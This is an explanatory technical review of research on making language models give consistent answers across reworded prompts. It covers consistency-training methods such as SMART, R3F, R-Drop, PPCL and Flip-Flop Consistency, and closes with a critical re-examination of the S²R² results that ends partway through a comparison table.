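This formula does not support the claim that longer reasoning helps. Both versions start from the same empty state, so A can't be larger than C, which means the upper limit rises with the number of steps. For example, if A and C are both 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the bracket equals 0.30 after one step and 0.35 after two, and it approaches 0.40. The formula also doesn't prove that some effect always remains, because it gives only an upper limit on the effect.

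Wang and colleagues gave four models the same questions with many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale where 0 means every prompt led to the same answer. As they told the models to use more reasoning steps, up to 16, the variation fell and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, the variation was 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.16 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the scores were closer, at 0.35 and 0.29. The prompts came from tools that search for better instructions, so some may have differed in more than wording.

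### Average scores and stability

More accurate models also varied less in those tests. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report a similar relation between prompts. They took 12,000 instructions and had a language model write ten variants of each, for 132,000 prompts in total. Qwen-plus answered them, and another model, Grok-4-fast, marked the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, they then compared the average mark with the standard deviation (SD) across its 11 versions:

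average mark = 93.60 − 1.083 × SD

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in average marks (R² = 0.70). Xie and colleagues call this a "scaling law" and suggest that the same features of a prompt make it both effective and stable.

A ceiling on the marks could explain part of the relation between accuracy and stability. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model that answers a share p of the versions correctly has marks with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.3 when p is 0.9 and 0 when p is 1, so the marks necessarily vary less as p approaches 1.

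The 1–100 scale leaves more room for variation, but a ceiling could still produce nearly the same line. Suppose that the best answers to every instruction score 93.6 and that six of the 11 versions score D points less, where D differs by instruction. The average is then 93.6 − 6D/11, and the standard deviation is √30 × D/11, which gives

average mark = 93.6 − 1.095 × SD

The numbers in this example were chosen to fit, so it shows only that a ceiling could produce the result. If a ceiling did produce it, the same failures would both lower the average and increase the spread, and good prompts would not need a separate feature to make them stable.

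The marking may also have exaggerated the spread, because the judge saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the full scale and give different marks even for subtle differences. Some variants may not have kept the original meaning, because one of the five rewriting methods deliberately made the instruction vaguer.

Xie and colleagues looked for features of good prompts by counting n-grams, in this case sequences of one to three words. Technical terms such as "algorithm" and directions such as "compare and contrast" were more common in the 3,247 instructions with high, stable scores than in the other 8,753. Subject matter could explain some of this, since "algorithm" appears mostly in programming tasks.

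They then tested the idea by adding technical terms and explicit directions to prompts for six kinds of task. The spread of the judge's marks fell in all six. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3 and the average mark fell from 78.9 to 72.6. Both also fell for health questions. A ceiling on marks would not explain these two results, because lower averages leave more room for variation. But adding detail can also make answers more alike by narrowing the task. In one of their examples, a request for a function to sort a list became a request for a particular sorting method, QuickSort.

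## How are models trained to be consistent across wordings?

Developers can train a model to give the right answer to reworded prompts as well as to the originals. They can also add a penalty for making different predictions when a prompt is reworded. Where researchers have tested the two methods separately, training on reworded prompts with correct answers produced most of the improvement, and the penalty added a smaller gain. Training with the penalty but no correct answers can ruin a model, because the model can avoid the penalty by giving the same answer to every question.

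### Training on reworded prompts

Fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer y:

L = −log P(y | x)

To train a model on a perturbed prompt x′, developers add −log P(y | x′) to the loss, where y is the correct answer to the original prompt. This term is 0.69 if the model gives y a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives y a probability of 0.9. The method assumes that y is also the correct answer to x′. If the edit changes the question so that y is no longer correct, the model learns a wrong answer.

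Training a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a fact can greatly improve consistency, even without an explicit penalty for inconsistency, as Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021) showed in *P-Adapters*. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, early language models that fill in missing words. BERT completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", but "Canada, which has the capital city" with "Winnipeg". A P-Adapter is a small network that changes the prompt's token vectors before they reach the first attention layer, while the rest of the model stays fixed. They trained it on about 40 wordings of each type of fact, keeping the answer to each fact the same across wordings.

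The adapters raised the share of correct answers by 12 to 26 percentage points. They raised consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer, by 36 to 50 points. They also helped with typos and with wordings that were not in their training data.

Results for larger models are mixed. In a comparison on 52 tasks by Seleznyov and colleagues (2025), LoRA adapters trained on varied prompts did not consistently improve robustness, according to *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026). LoRA did help when Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues trained it on clean and perturbed prompts with correct answers.

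### Measuring the gap between two predictions

A consistency penalty needs a measure of how far apart two predictions are. Most methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "75" and "300". After the original prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 (P). After a typo, it gives 0.5 and 0.5 (Q). Using natural logarithms,

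KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

Because the result depends on the direction, many methods add or average the two, which gives a symmetric KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead compares each distribution with their average M, which here is 0.7 and 0.3:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) = ½ (0.116 + 0.087) = 0.10

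Both divergences are 0 when the distributions are identical. KL and JS differ most when the model is confident under both wordings but changes its answer. If the probability of "75" falls from 0.99 to 0.01, KL is 4.5 and JS is 0.64. If it falls from 0.9999 to 0.0001, KL roughly doubles to 9.2, but JS rises only to 0.69, close to its upper limit of ln 2. A few confident reversals can therefore dominate a KL penalty but have less influence on a JS penalty.

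### Noise instead of rewording

The best-known consistency methods from 2019 to 2021 disturb the numbers inside the model instead of showing it reworded prompts. Their main purpose was to improve fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues compare S²R² with two of these methods, SMART and R3F.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, search for the small change to a prompt's embeddings that alters the prediction most. For each training example, the loss is

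L = task loss + λ × max [KL(f(x̃)‖f(x)) + KL(f(x)‖f(x̃))], where ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x holds the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, x̃ is the disturbed version, ε limits the size of the disturbance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm starts with a tiny random disturbance and calculates the direction in which the divergence grows fastest. It then moves x̃ in that direction and reduces the disturbance if it exceeds ε.

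SMART also penalises the symmetric KL divergence between the updated model's predictions and those of a running average of its earlier versions. This keeps a small dataset from changing the model too much in a single update.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the search with random noise z. Their method, R3F, uses the loss

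L = task loss + λ × [KL(f(x)‖f(x + z)) + KL(f(x + z)‖f(x))]

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" estimates that an ordinary training step requires as much computation as three forward passes through the model. An R3F step requires as much as four, and a SMART step at least six. The "representational collapse" in the title is the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's general-purpose representations, which is a different problem from collapse to a constant answer.

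Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, leave the prompt and its embeddings alone and use the randomness of dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random share of the model's units at each step. R-Drop runs every example twice, with different units switched off, and compares the two predictions P₁ and P₂:

L = −log P₁(y | x) − log P₂(y | x) + (α/2) [KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁)]

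The factor α sets the strength of the penalty. Each step costs about as much as doubling the number of examples in it.

All three methods improved ordinary test scores. SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small entailment dataset, but by only 0.1 points on a sentiment dataset. R3F raised BART's score for summarising Reddit posts from 24.2 to 30.3 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. R-Drop raised the average score on eight translation tasks from 32.4 to 34.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

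The tests did not reword the inputs, so these gains are not evidence of robustness to rewording. The noise also poorly imitates a real edit. SMART changed each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001, whereas a typo replaces whole tokens and a paraphrase also changes how many tokens there are and their order.

Researchers have continued to modify these methods. For example, *Quantum-Inspired Fidelity-based Divergence* (2025) tests R-Drop with a different divergence. Replacing the noise with real rewordings was more important for robustness to wording.

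### Penalties on real rewordings

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) studied requests to voice assistants in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to identify the intent (setting an alarm) and label the slots, which are details such as the time and date. They changed the wording of requests using synonyms, paraphrases and oronyms, which are words that sound alike. When "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", the model mistook "mi moore" for a person and looked for an email contact instead of turning up the lights.

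Their method, PPCL, combines three losses:

L = λ₁ × cross-entropy on the clean prompt + λ₂ × cross-entropy on the perturbed prompt + λ₃ × JS penalty

For oronyms and synonyms, the number of words stays the same, so the two outputs can be compared position by position. The penalty is the JS divergence at each output position, averaged over all positions. Paraphrases can change the length of the output, so PPCL averages the predictions over each output and compares the two averages.

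Averaging in this way discards the order of the words. If one output is certain to be "75" followed by "300", and the other "300" followed by "75", both averages give each number a probability of 0.5. The penalty is zero, although the outputs differ at every position.

Qiang and colleagues tested each part of the loss on LLaMA 7B. The table shows how much each version reduced the performance drop rate, averaged over the three kinds of perturbation. Every version also included training on the clean prompts.

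| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Intent | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| JS penalty only | 9% | 15% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 perturbed examples with labels | 46% | 49% |
| About 50,000 perturbed examples with labels | 58% | 59% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 perturbed examples with labels, and JS penalty | 59% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from labelled perturbed examples, but the penalty made a small set of them about as useful as a set roughly ten times larger. The penalty raised recovery on slots from 47% to 85% for synonyms, but recovery on intent only from 46% to 47% for oronyms. Qiang and colleagues say that PPCL beat the larger set in five of six comparisons, but their figures show four wins, a tie and a loss.

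The same procedures generated the perturbations for training and testing, so the results do not show that PPCL protects against other kinds of edit. The filter for unsuitable rewordings is also weak, because it kept any pair with a BERTScore of at least 0.85, and BERTScore often barely changes when a rewording changes a number or a negation. If such a pair passes the filter, the penalty trains the model to ignore a difference that matters.

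Other methods from 2024 and 2025 compare different things. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, describe several:

- Yan and colleagues (2024) pull together the hidden states for paraphrases of an instruction and push apart those for cases with the same instruction but a different input and answer. Accuracy on perturbed instructions rose by an average of 2.5% over continued instruction tuning.
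- Zhao and colleagues (2024) sample several written answers, score them, and train the model to prefer the better ones. By their measure of agreement between answers, a 13-billion-parameter model, Vicuna, became more consistent than GPT-4.
- Fu and Barez (2025) return to the idea of a worst case. Their method learns a change to the model's internal representation that acts as a difficult paraphrase, then trains the model on it. This improved the worst-case win rate by 0.5% to 4%.

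### Collapse to a constant answer

A consistency penalty compares a model's predictions only with each other, so a model that answers "Yes" to every question gets no penalty, however many of its answers are wrong.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images and text, to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they used only a symmetric KL penalty between paraphrases, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question within the first pass through the training data, and its accuracy fell to chance.

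They prevented the collapse by adding cross-entropy on the correct answer for both wordings:

L = ½ [KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P)] − λ [log P(y) + log P′(y)]

Here P and P′ are the predictions for the two wordings, and λ was 1. With this loss, giving every question the same answer is no longer the best solution. Suppose that half the questions have the answer "no" and that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.999 every time. The KL terms are zero, but each of the two wordings of a "no" question adds −ln 0.001, or 6.9, so the average loss over all pairs is about 6.9. A model that always gave both answers a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 1.4, and one that was confidently right would have a loss near 0.

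Training on 500 pairs, with an adapter equal in size to 0.1% of the model's parameters, reduced flips from 23 of 158 questions to 7. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average change in the log-odds of "Yes" after a paraphrase also fell, from 1.63 to 0.33. On PadChest, a Spanish X-ray dataset not used in training, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

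These results show that an accuracy loss can prevent collapse, but it is less clear how much the KL penalty contributes. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that consistency improved less when the accuracy loss had more weight, which suggests that the penalty helped. However, their main comparison does not include a model trained on both wordings with only the accuracy loss, and that kind of training accounted for most of PPCL's improvement.

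The location of the adapter also mattered. Training layers 0 to 10 reduced the changes in log-odds by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. The researchers had chosen layers 15 to 19 because a feature at layer 17 responded to how a question was phrased, but the layer where sensitivity is visible is not necessarily the best place to correct it.

### Training without labels

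Correct answers are expensive to collect, so Hejabi and colleagues use the model's own majority vote instead. Flip-Flop Consistency works as follows:

1. Give the model the same question in several wordings and record the answer it favours under each.
2. If more than half the wordings produce the same answer, treat that answer as correct. Otherwise, skip the question.
3. Train the model with cross-entropy to give the majority answer under every wording.
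4. Average the predictions from the most confident majority wordings, then use KL divergence to pull the other wordings towards that average. A JS penalty also keeps the confident wordings close together.

Swarm distillation, an earlier label-free method, trains a model to give more similar answers across all wordings, including those that produce poor answers. Hejabi and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 prompt templates each. The table gives averages over the datasets. Agreement is the chance that two templates produce the same answer. F1 is a measure of classification accuracy, and its spread is the standard deviation of F1 across templates.

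| Training | Agreement (%) | F1 | Spread of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Majority vote only | 78.6 | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | 78.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the majority vote. The extra alignment in step 4 adds 0.6 points of F1 but does not increase agreement.

The method depends on the majority usually being right. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the untrained model's F1 was only 11.5. Training raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered F1 to 10.0. Hejabi and colleagues found no sign of a general collapse on the four entailment datasets they checked, where hidden states for questions with different answers stayed as far apart as before or moved further apart.

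Some of the gain may have little to do with wording. Training on one dataset raised F1 on the others by an average of 7.6 points, close to the 8.9-point gain on the training dataset. The study takes each answer from the probabilities of the possible labels, a form of the scoring that Hua and colleagues found unreliable across templates. The training may therefore partly teach the model to put high probability on a valid label, which would raise scores on many datasets.

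The improvement extended to new templates. When Hejabi and colleagues trained models on 5 or 10 templates and tested them on others, F1 and agreement generally rose with the number of training templates. They did not test typos or other edits within the questions, or answers longer than a label.

### Removing the average shift

Zhou and colleagues correct a model's outputs without retraining the whole model. Their method uses the fact that random edits can shift a module's output in a consistent direction, even if the changes to its input average zero. Suppose a unit turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive inputs unchanged. An input of 0 gives an output of 0, but if noise adds 1 to the input half the time and subtracts 1 the other half, the outputs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

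Zhou and colleagues call this average change perturbation-induced bias:

bias(x) = E[M(x + δ) − M(x)]

M is the module's output, δ is the random disturbance, and E is the average over disturbances. Debiasing replaces M(x) with M(x) − b, where b is an estimate of the bias.

They also derive a limit on how far the output can move. For m prompts, with probability at least 1 − φ, every shift stays below

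ε = C + √(Vm/φ)

where C is the largest average shift in either direction and V is an upper limit on the variance of the shifts. Making the model's response less variable reduces only the second term, so a large average shift has to be corrected directly.

Whether subtracting a constant improves accuracy depends on how the edits move the outputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above 0, and two prompts with different correct answers score −2 and +2 before the edits.

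| Average scores after edits | Effect of subtracting a constant |
|---|---|
| +1 and +5 | Subtracting 3 restores both scores |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | Any constant moves one score away from 0 and the other towards it |
| −4 and +4 | No correction is needed, because the edits made both answers more secure |

A more flexible version makes b a linear function of the features that enter the module, so the correction can vary from prompt to prompt, unlike the steering vector in *Fragile Reasoning*. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit linear functions, estimates this function from pairs of clean and perturbed prompts and doesn't require correct answers. The correction adds almost no computation when the model answers.

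Zhou and colleagues tested the linear version on classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. They used base versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One set of tests changed the prompt's format, and the other added typos, invisible characters or markup. The table shows averages over tasks, with changes in accuracy as percentages of the original accuracy.

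| Edits and model | Loss from edits | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format, Olmo 3 7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format, Qwen3 8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text, Olmo 3 7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text, Qwen3 8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The losses are larger than on typical tasks because the study included only tasks where perturbation lowered accuracy by more than 1%. The recovery figures also vary greatly. For Llama with format changes, the standard deviation across tasks was 96.6 percentage points, so the correction must have considerably reduced accuracy on some tasks.

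Debiasing lowers accuracy on clean prompts, so it is useful only when enough prompts are perturbed. For Llama with text edits, it recovers about 14% of the original accuracy on perturbed prompts and loses 16% on clean ones. By this rough calculation, it improves overall accuracy only if more than half of users' prompts contain such edits. For Qwen with format changes, the threshold is about 15%. Zhou and colleagues also describe an extra regression term that lets developers reduce the damage to clean prompts by giving up some of the recovery.

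The study also offers certificates, which are mathematical guarantees about accuracy under random edits. For a single prompt, if the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than the expected shift plus an allowance for random variation, the model should answer at least 90% of the prompt's edited versions correctly. A second type of certificate extends the guarantee to new prompts from the same distribution. Both types assume the kind of edits used to estimate the shift, so they do not cover every possible rewording or edits chosen by an attacker.

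Debiasing raised the average share of certified prompts from 9% to 56% for Qwen with format changes, but only from 9% to 14% for Olmo with text edits. In separate checks, the models answered nearly all perturbed versions of certified prompts correctly, so the guarantees were sound in these tests, but many prompts remained uncertified.

The evidence for longer outputs is preliminary. Zhou and colleagues corrected hidden states in Qwen while it answered questions, solved math problems and wrote short summaries. Correcting at layer 8 recovered between 69% and 112% of the lost performance on four datasets, but correcting at layer 32 lowered performance further on all four. Sadanandan and Behzadan likewise found that early layers were the best place to train an adapter.

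### Labels, costs and choice of method

The next table compares the methods. For SMART, R3F, R-Drop and PPCL, the task loss needs correct answers, but the consistency penalty does not.

| Method | What it perturbs | What it compares | Correct answers needed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded examples | Prompt text | Each prediction with the correct answer | Yes | One more training example per rewording |
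| SMART | Embeddings, in the worst direction | Predictions before and after the noise, and before and after each update | Yes | At least twice ordinary training |
| R3F | Embeddings, at random | Predictions before and after the noise | Yes | About a third more than ordinary training |
| R-Drop | Which units are active | Two predictions for the same input | Yes | About twice ordinary training per step |
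| PPCL | Prompt text | Predictions for two wordings, and each with the correct answer | Yes | Two examples per step, plus the cost of creating rewordings |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | Prompt template | Each wording with the majority | No | Every template for every question |
| Debiasing | Prompt text or format | Module outputs for clean and perturbed prompts | No | A linear regression, after running many perturbed prompts |

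These studies use different models, tasks and edits, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. A developer who has correct answers to train on has good reason to start by adding reworded examples, then test whether a JS or KL penalty helps further. For a developer without correct answers, Flip-Flop Consistency is a reasonable choice if the model's majority answer is usually right. Developers can check that on a small labelled sample before training, and measure both accuracy and agreement afterwards.

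## Does segment-level training beat sequence-level consistency?

Published evidence does not yet show that segment-level training beats sequence-level consistency. S²R² (Semantic Segment Robustness Regularisation), from Li and colleagues, produced less drift than two older consistency methods when a model summarised a kind of text it had not trained on. On familiar text the results were mixed, and for the largest model S²R² had the most drift. S²R² also differs from the older methods in several ways, so even its good results may not come from comparing segments.

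### What an average hides

The case for S²R² starts from the claim that a sequence-level penalty dilutes local failures, because it combines every position of the output in one number. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens. At one of them, the KL divergence between the predictions after the clean and perturbed prompts is 2.0, and at the other 49 it is 0.01. The average is

(2.0 + 49 × 0.01) / 50 = 0.0498

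An answer with a divergence of 0.05 at every token has almost the same average, although none of its predictions has changed much. The average does hide the failure when it is used to report drift.

Training differs because it follows the gradient of the average rather than its value. Each token contributes its own gradient, which is usually larger where the predictions differ more. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "75" and "300", and the model gives "75" a probability of 0.9 after the original prompt. If P is that prediction, held fixed, and Q is the prediction after the perturbed prompt, the gradient of KL(P‖Q) with respect to Q's raw score for "75" is Q(75) − P(75).

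| Probability of "75" after the perturbed prompt | KL divergence | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.076 | 2.0 | 0.82 |

The failing token's gradient is about 16 times as large as each stable token's. The 49 small gradients could together outweigh it if they all changed the model's weights in the same direction, but they come from different words in different contexts, so they will probably partly cancel. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) trains image-and-text models to handle reworded instructions, and it uses a per-token penalty partly because every token then supplies a gradient.

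There is still a case for giving the worst part of an answer extra weight. The gradient in the table cannot exceed 1, so a divergence of 4 would get little more weight than a divergence of 2. And if the answer had 500 tokens instead of 50, averaging would divide the failing token's gradient by 500.

But training can give a failing token extra weight without using segments. The smooth maximum that S²R² applies to segment drifts would work equally well on token divergences. In the 50-token example, with β at 10, it would put more than 99.9% of its weight on the failing token.

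Segments also bring an averaging problem of their own, since S²R² averages the hidden states in a segment before it compares them. Suppose a segment has ten tokens whose hidden states are identical, and rewording turns one of them at right angles to the rest. Comparing token by token gives a cosine distance of 1 for that token and an average of 0.1. Comparing the two averaged vectors gives

1 − 0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.006

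Averaging first makes the change look about 16 times smaller. The exact ratio would vary because real hidden states differ, but a segment-level loss can dilute a one-word error more than a token-level loss does.

### The objective and its penalty on adapter size

S²R² adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = cross-entropy + λ_sem × segment drift loss + λ_stab × norm penalty

The cross-entropy term trains the model to produce the reference summary, and it also makes a constant answer costly. In the pseudocode, it applies only to the original article. The drift loss combines the average segment drift with the smooth maximum, using the costs from optimal transport. The norm penalty limits the size of the LoRA adapter:

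norm penalty = Σ ‖B‖ × ‖A‖

The sum runs over the adapter matrices for the query and key projections in every layer. ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Attention weights depend on how well one token's query vector matches other tokens' key vectors, so these projections determine where the model attends.

If rewording changes the hidden states from H to H + ε, the queries become

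(H + ε)(W₀ + BAᵀ) = H(W₀ + BAᵀ) + εW₀ + εBAᵀ

The pretrained weights produce the shift εW₀, and the adapter adds εBAᵀ. A larger adapter can add a larger shift, which is why its size is penalised.

By this reasoning, the norm penalty can stop fine-tuning from making attention less stable, but it cannot make attention more stable than it was in the pretrained model, because even an adapter of size zero would leave εW₀ unchanged. An adapter can also reduce the effect of a change in the prompt. Suppose a typo shifts a query value by 1.0 through the pretrained weights. An adapter that adds 0.5 increases the shift to 1.5, while one that adds −0.8 reduces it to 0.2. The norm penalty penalizes both, and all else being equal it penalizes the helpful one more, because producing −0.8 takes a larger update.

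*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes the more direct approach of penalising changes in attention, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between attention weights. Li and colleagues rejected such a penalty because comparing every attention matrix takes a lot of computation and may make gradients unstable.

Limiting an adapter's size has other benefits, separate from robustness to rewording. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) presents a version of LoRA that cannot exceed a chosen norm. It trained well over a wider range of learning rates than ordinary LoRA and, on image tasks, forgot less of what the original model had learned.

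Adapter size may also be the wrong thing to limit. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, studied how an update spreads over the independent directions in which it can change a weight matrix. In an adapter for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the update was so concentrated that it used the equivalent of only 361 of the 896 available directions. With a penalty on this concentration, the model fitted its new training data slightly better and forgot less. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text was 14.7, compared with 19.6 for ordinary LoRA. One of their two methods rewards a larger Frobenius norm as long as no single direction exceeds a limit, which is nearly the opposite of the S²R² penalty. Because they measured forgetting and not drift, their results are a reason for caution about using adapter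 size as a proxy but don't refute it.

### The PAC-Bayesian reading

Li and colleagues also justify the norm penalty with PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data already seen. A common form of the limit is

expected error ≤ observed error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n)]

P is a probability distribution over models, chosen before training, and Q is the distribution after training. The number of examples is n, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. If Q is far from P, the KL term is large and the limit is weaker.

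For S²R², P is centred on the pretrained model with no adapter, and Q on the trained adapter. If both are normal distributions with the same variance τ², the KL term depends only on the size of the adapter:

KL(Q‖P) = (1 / 2τ²) × Σ (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

This contains the sum of squares, whereas the penalty uses the product ‖A‖ × ‖B‖. The two are related by

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² + 2 × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

so the product controls most of the KL term if A and B are about equally large. In the eight baseline runs for which Li and colleagues report both quantities, the product part makes up 64% to 82% of the KL term. That is good enough for a rough proxy, although they do not report the same check for adapters trained with S²R².

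They state that the theory is an interpretation, not a guarantee, and the numbers support that caution. Their KL values match the formula with τ = 1. The theorem would then apply to a model with random noise of standard deviation 1 in every adapter weight. In a 768 by 8 adapter matrix, that noise alone would have a norm of about 78, while all the A matrices in one of the BART adapters have a combined norm of about 19. A model with that much noise would behave nothing like the one they tested.

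The reading matters for the results because Li and colleagues add the square-root term to their empirical risk and report the total as a "complexity-adjusted" score. S²R² has the best total in all four within-dataset comparisons. But its training objective directly penalises adapter size, so a small adapter is expected. Its advantage on the adjusted score therefore partly reflects meeting its own training target, so the unadjusted measures are better evidence of robustness.

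### Results on the training dataset

The tests used two small models, BART-base and Flan-T5-base, and Mistral 7B Instruct. The models summarised news from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and biomedical articles from PubMed. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the wording of the article, while XSum summaries rephrase it more freely. The edits were made to these articles. Typos and deleted words always appeared together, so the results do not show the effect of deletion alone.

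The comparison methods were R3F and SMART, which add noise to the embeddings. All the models used LoRA. In the table, inconsistency is 1 minus the BERTScore between the clean and perturbed outputs. Risk is the empirical risk, which gives inconsistency a weight of 0.8 and the performance drop rate and edit rate weights of 0.1 each. Both measures are averages over the three kinds of edit, and lower is better.

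| Model and dataset | Inconsistency: R3F | SMART | S²R² | Risk: R3F | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.624 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.583 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| BART, XSum | 0.432 | 0.222 | 0.214 | 0.419 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| T5, PubMed | 0.568 | 0.609 | 0.178 | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| Mistral, PubMed | 0.519 | 0.488 | 0.553 | 0.467 | 0.442 | 0.495 (corrected) |

With BART, S²R² was far more consistent than R3F but no better overall than SMART. It was slightly worse than SMART on CNN/DailyMail, and on XSum their risks differed by only 0.0004. Li and colleagues give no error margins and do not say how many times they trained each model, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

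The most striking claim made for S²R² is that it reduced the average performance drop on CNN/DailyMail by 81% compared with SMART. That figure compares average drops of 0.0012 for S²R² and 0.0064 for SMART, but the S²R² average apparently lets small gains after typos and synonyms partly offset the loss after paraphrasing. The column heading specifies absolute values, which give averages of 0.0026 and 0.0065, a reduction of 60%. Either way, the practical difference is tiny. If a model's ROUGE-L score on the original articles were 0.30, it would fall by about 0.002 with SMART and by less than 0.001 with S²R².

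For Mistral, the printed risk of S²R² is 0.4419, exactly the same as SMART's. The formula gives a different result:

0.8 × 0.5530 + 0.1 × 0.0749 + 0.1 × 0.4550 = 0.495

The printed figure is probably a copying error, because the complexity-adjusted score of 0.553 also fits a risk of 0.495. Li and colleagues describe S²R² as comparable to the strongest baseline here, but with the corrected figure it is worse than both. It was the least consistent of the three methods under every kind of edit. Its ROUGE-L scores fell less, by 7.5% on average compared with 12.3% for SMART, so its summaries changed more but kept more of their overlap with the reference. Of the four results, this is the least favourable to S²R² and also the most important, because Mistral is by far the largest of the three models and the closest to the chat models people use.

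### The missing figure for T5

The T5 result looks like a large win for S²R², but there is reason to doubt it. The table has no performance drop rate for paraphrased articles, and no average. Both can be worked out from the risk. Subtracting the parts due to inconsistency and edit rate leaves

0.2355 − 0.8 × 0.1776 − 0.1 × 0.1195 = 0.0815

The average drop rate must therefore have an absolute value of 0.815, so the three rates add up to 2.44. The rates for typos and synonyms are 0.32 and 0.16, which leaves 1.96 for paraphrases, or more if the signs differ.

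A performance drop rate cannot exceed 1, because a ROUGE score cannot fall below zero. A rate with a magnitude of 1.96 must therefore be negative, which means the ROUGE-L score roughly tripled when the model summarised paraphrased articles. Li and colleagues instead treat this result as a fall in ROUGE.

Such a rise suggests that the summaries of the original articles were poor. Paraphrasing changed only about 21% of the words in the output, which can raise ROUGE-L by at most about 0.21 if the summaries and references are similar in length. Going from an original score of R to 2.96R is an increase of 1.96R, so R can be at most 0.21/1.96, or about 0.11. This limit is rough because it uses averages over many summaries, but 0.11 is very low for a summariser.

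T5 might then be consistent because it writes much the same text whatever the article says. That would give it a low edit rate and high similarity between its outputs, but its summaries would be useless. The missing cell does not prove that this happened, and the risk value itself might be wrong. T5's clean ROUGE score would probably settle this, but Li and colleagues report no clean ROUGE scores for any model. They write in their summary that S²R² maintains "competitive clean performance", but the performance drop rate cannot support that claim because it is a ratio. A summariser that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and one that falls from 0.10 to 0.09 both have a rate of 0.10.

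### Transfer to another dataset

The strongest evidence for S²R² comes from testing each BART model on a dataset it had not been trained on. The model trained on CNN/DailyMail summarised PubMed articles, and the one trained on XSum summarised CNN/DailyMail articles.

| Measure | CNN/DailyMail to PubMed: SMART | S²R² | XSum to CNN/DailyMail: SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency after typos and deletions | 0.192 | 0.101 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
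| Inconsistency after synonyms | 0.194 (corrected) | 0.092 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Inconsistency after paraphrasing | 0.612 | 0.367 | 0.811 | 0.600 |
| Risk | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.270 |

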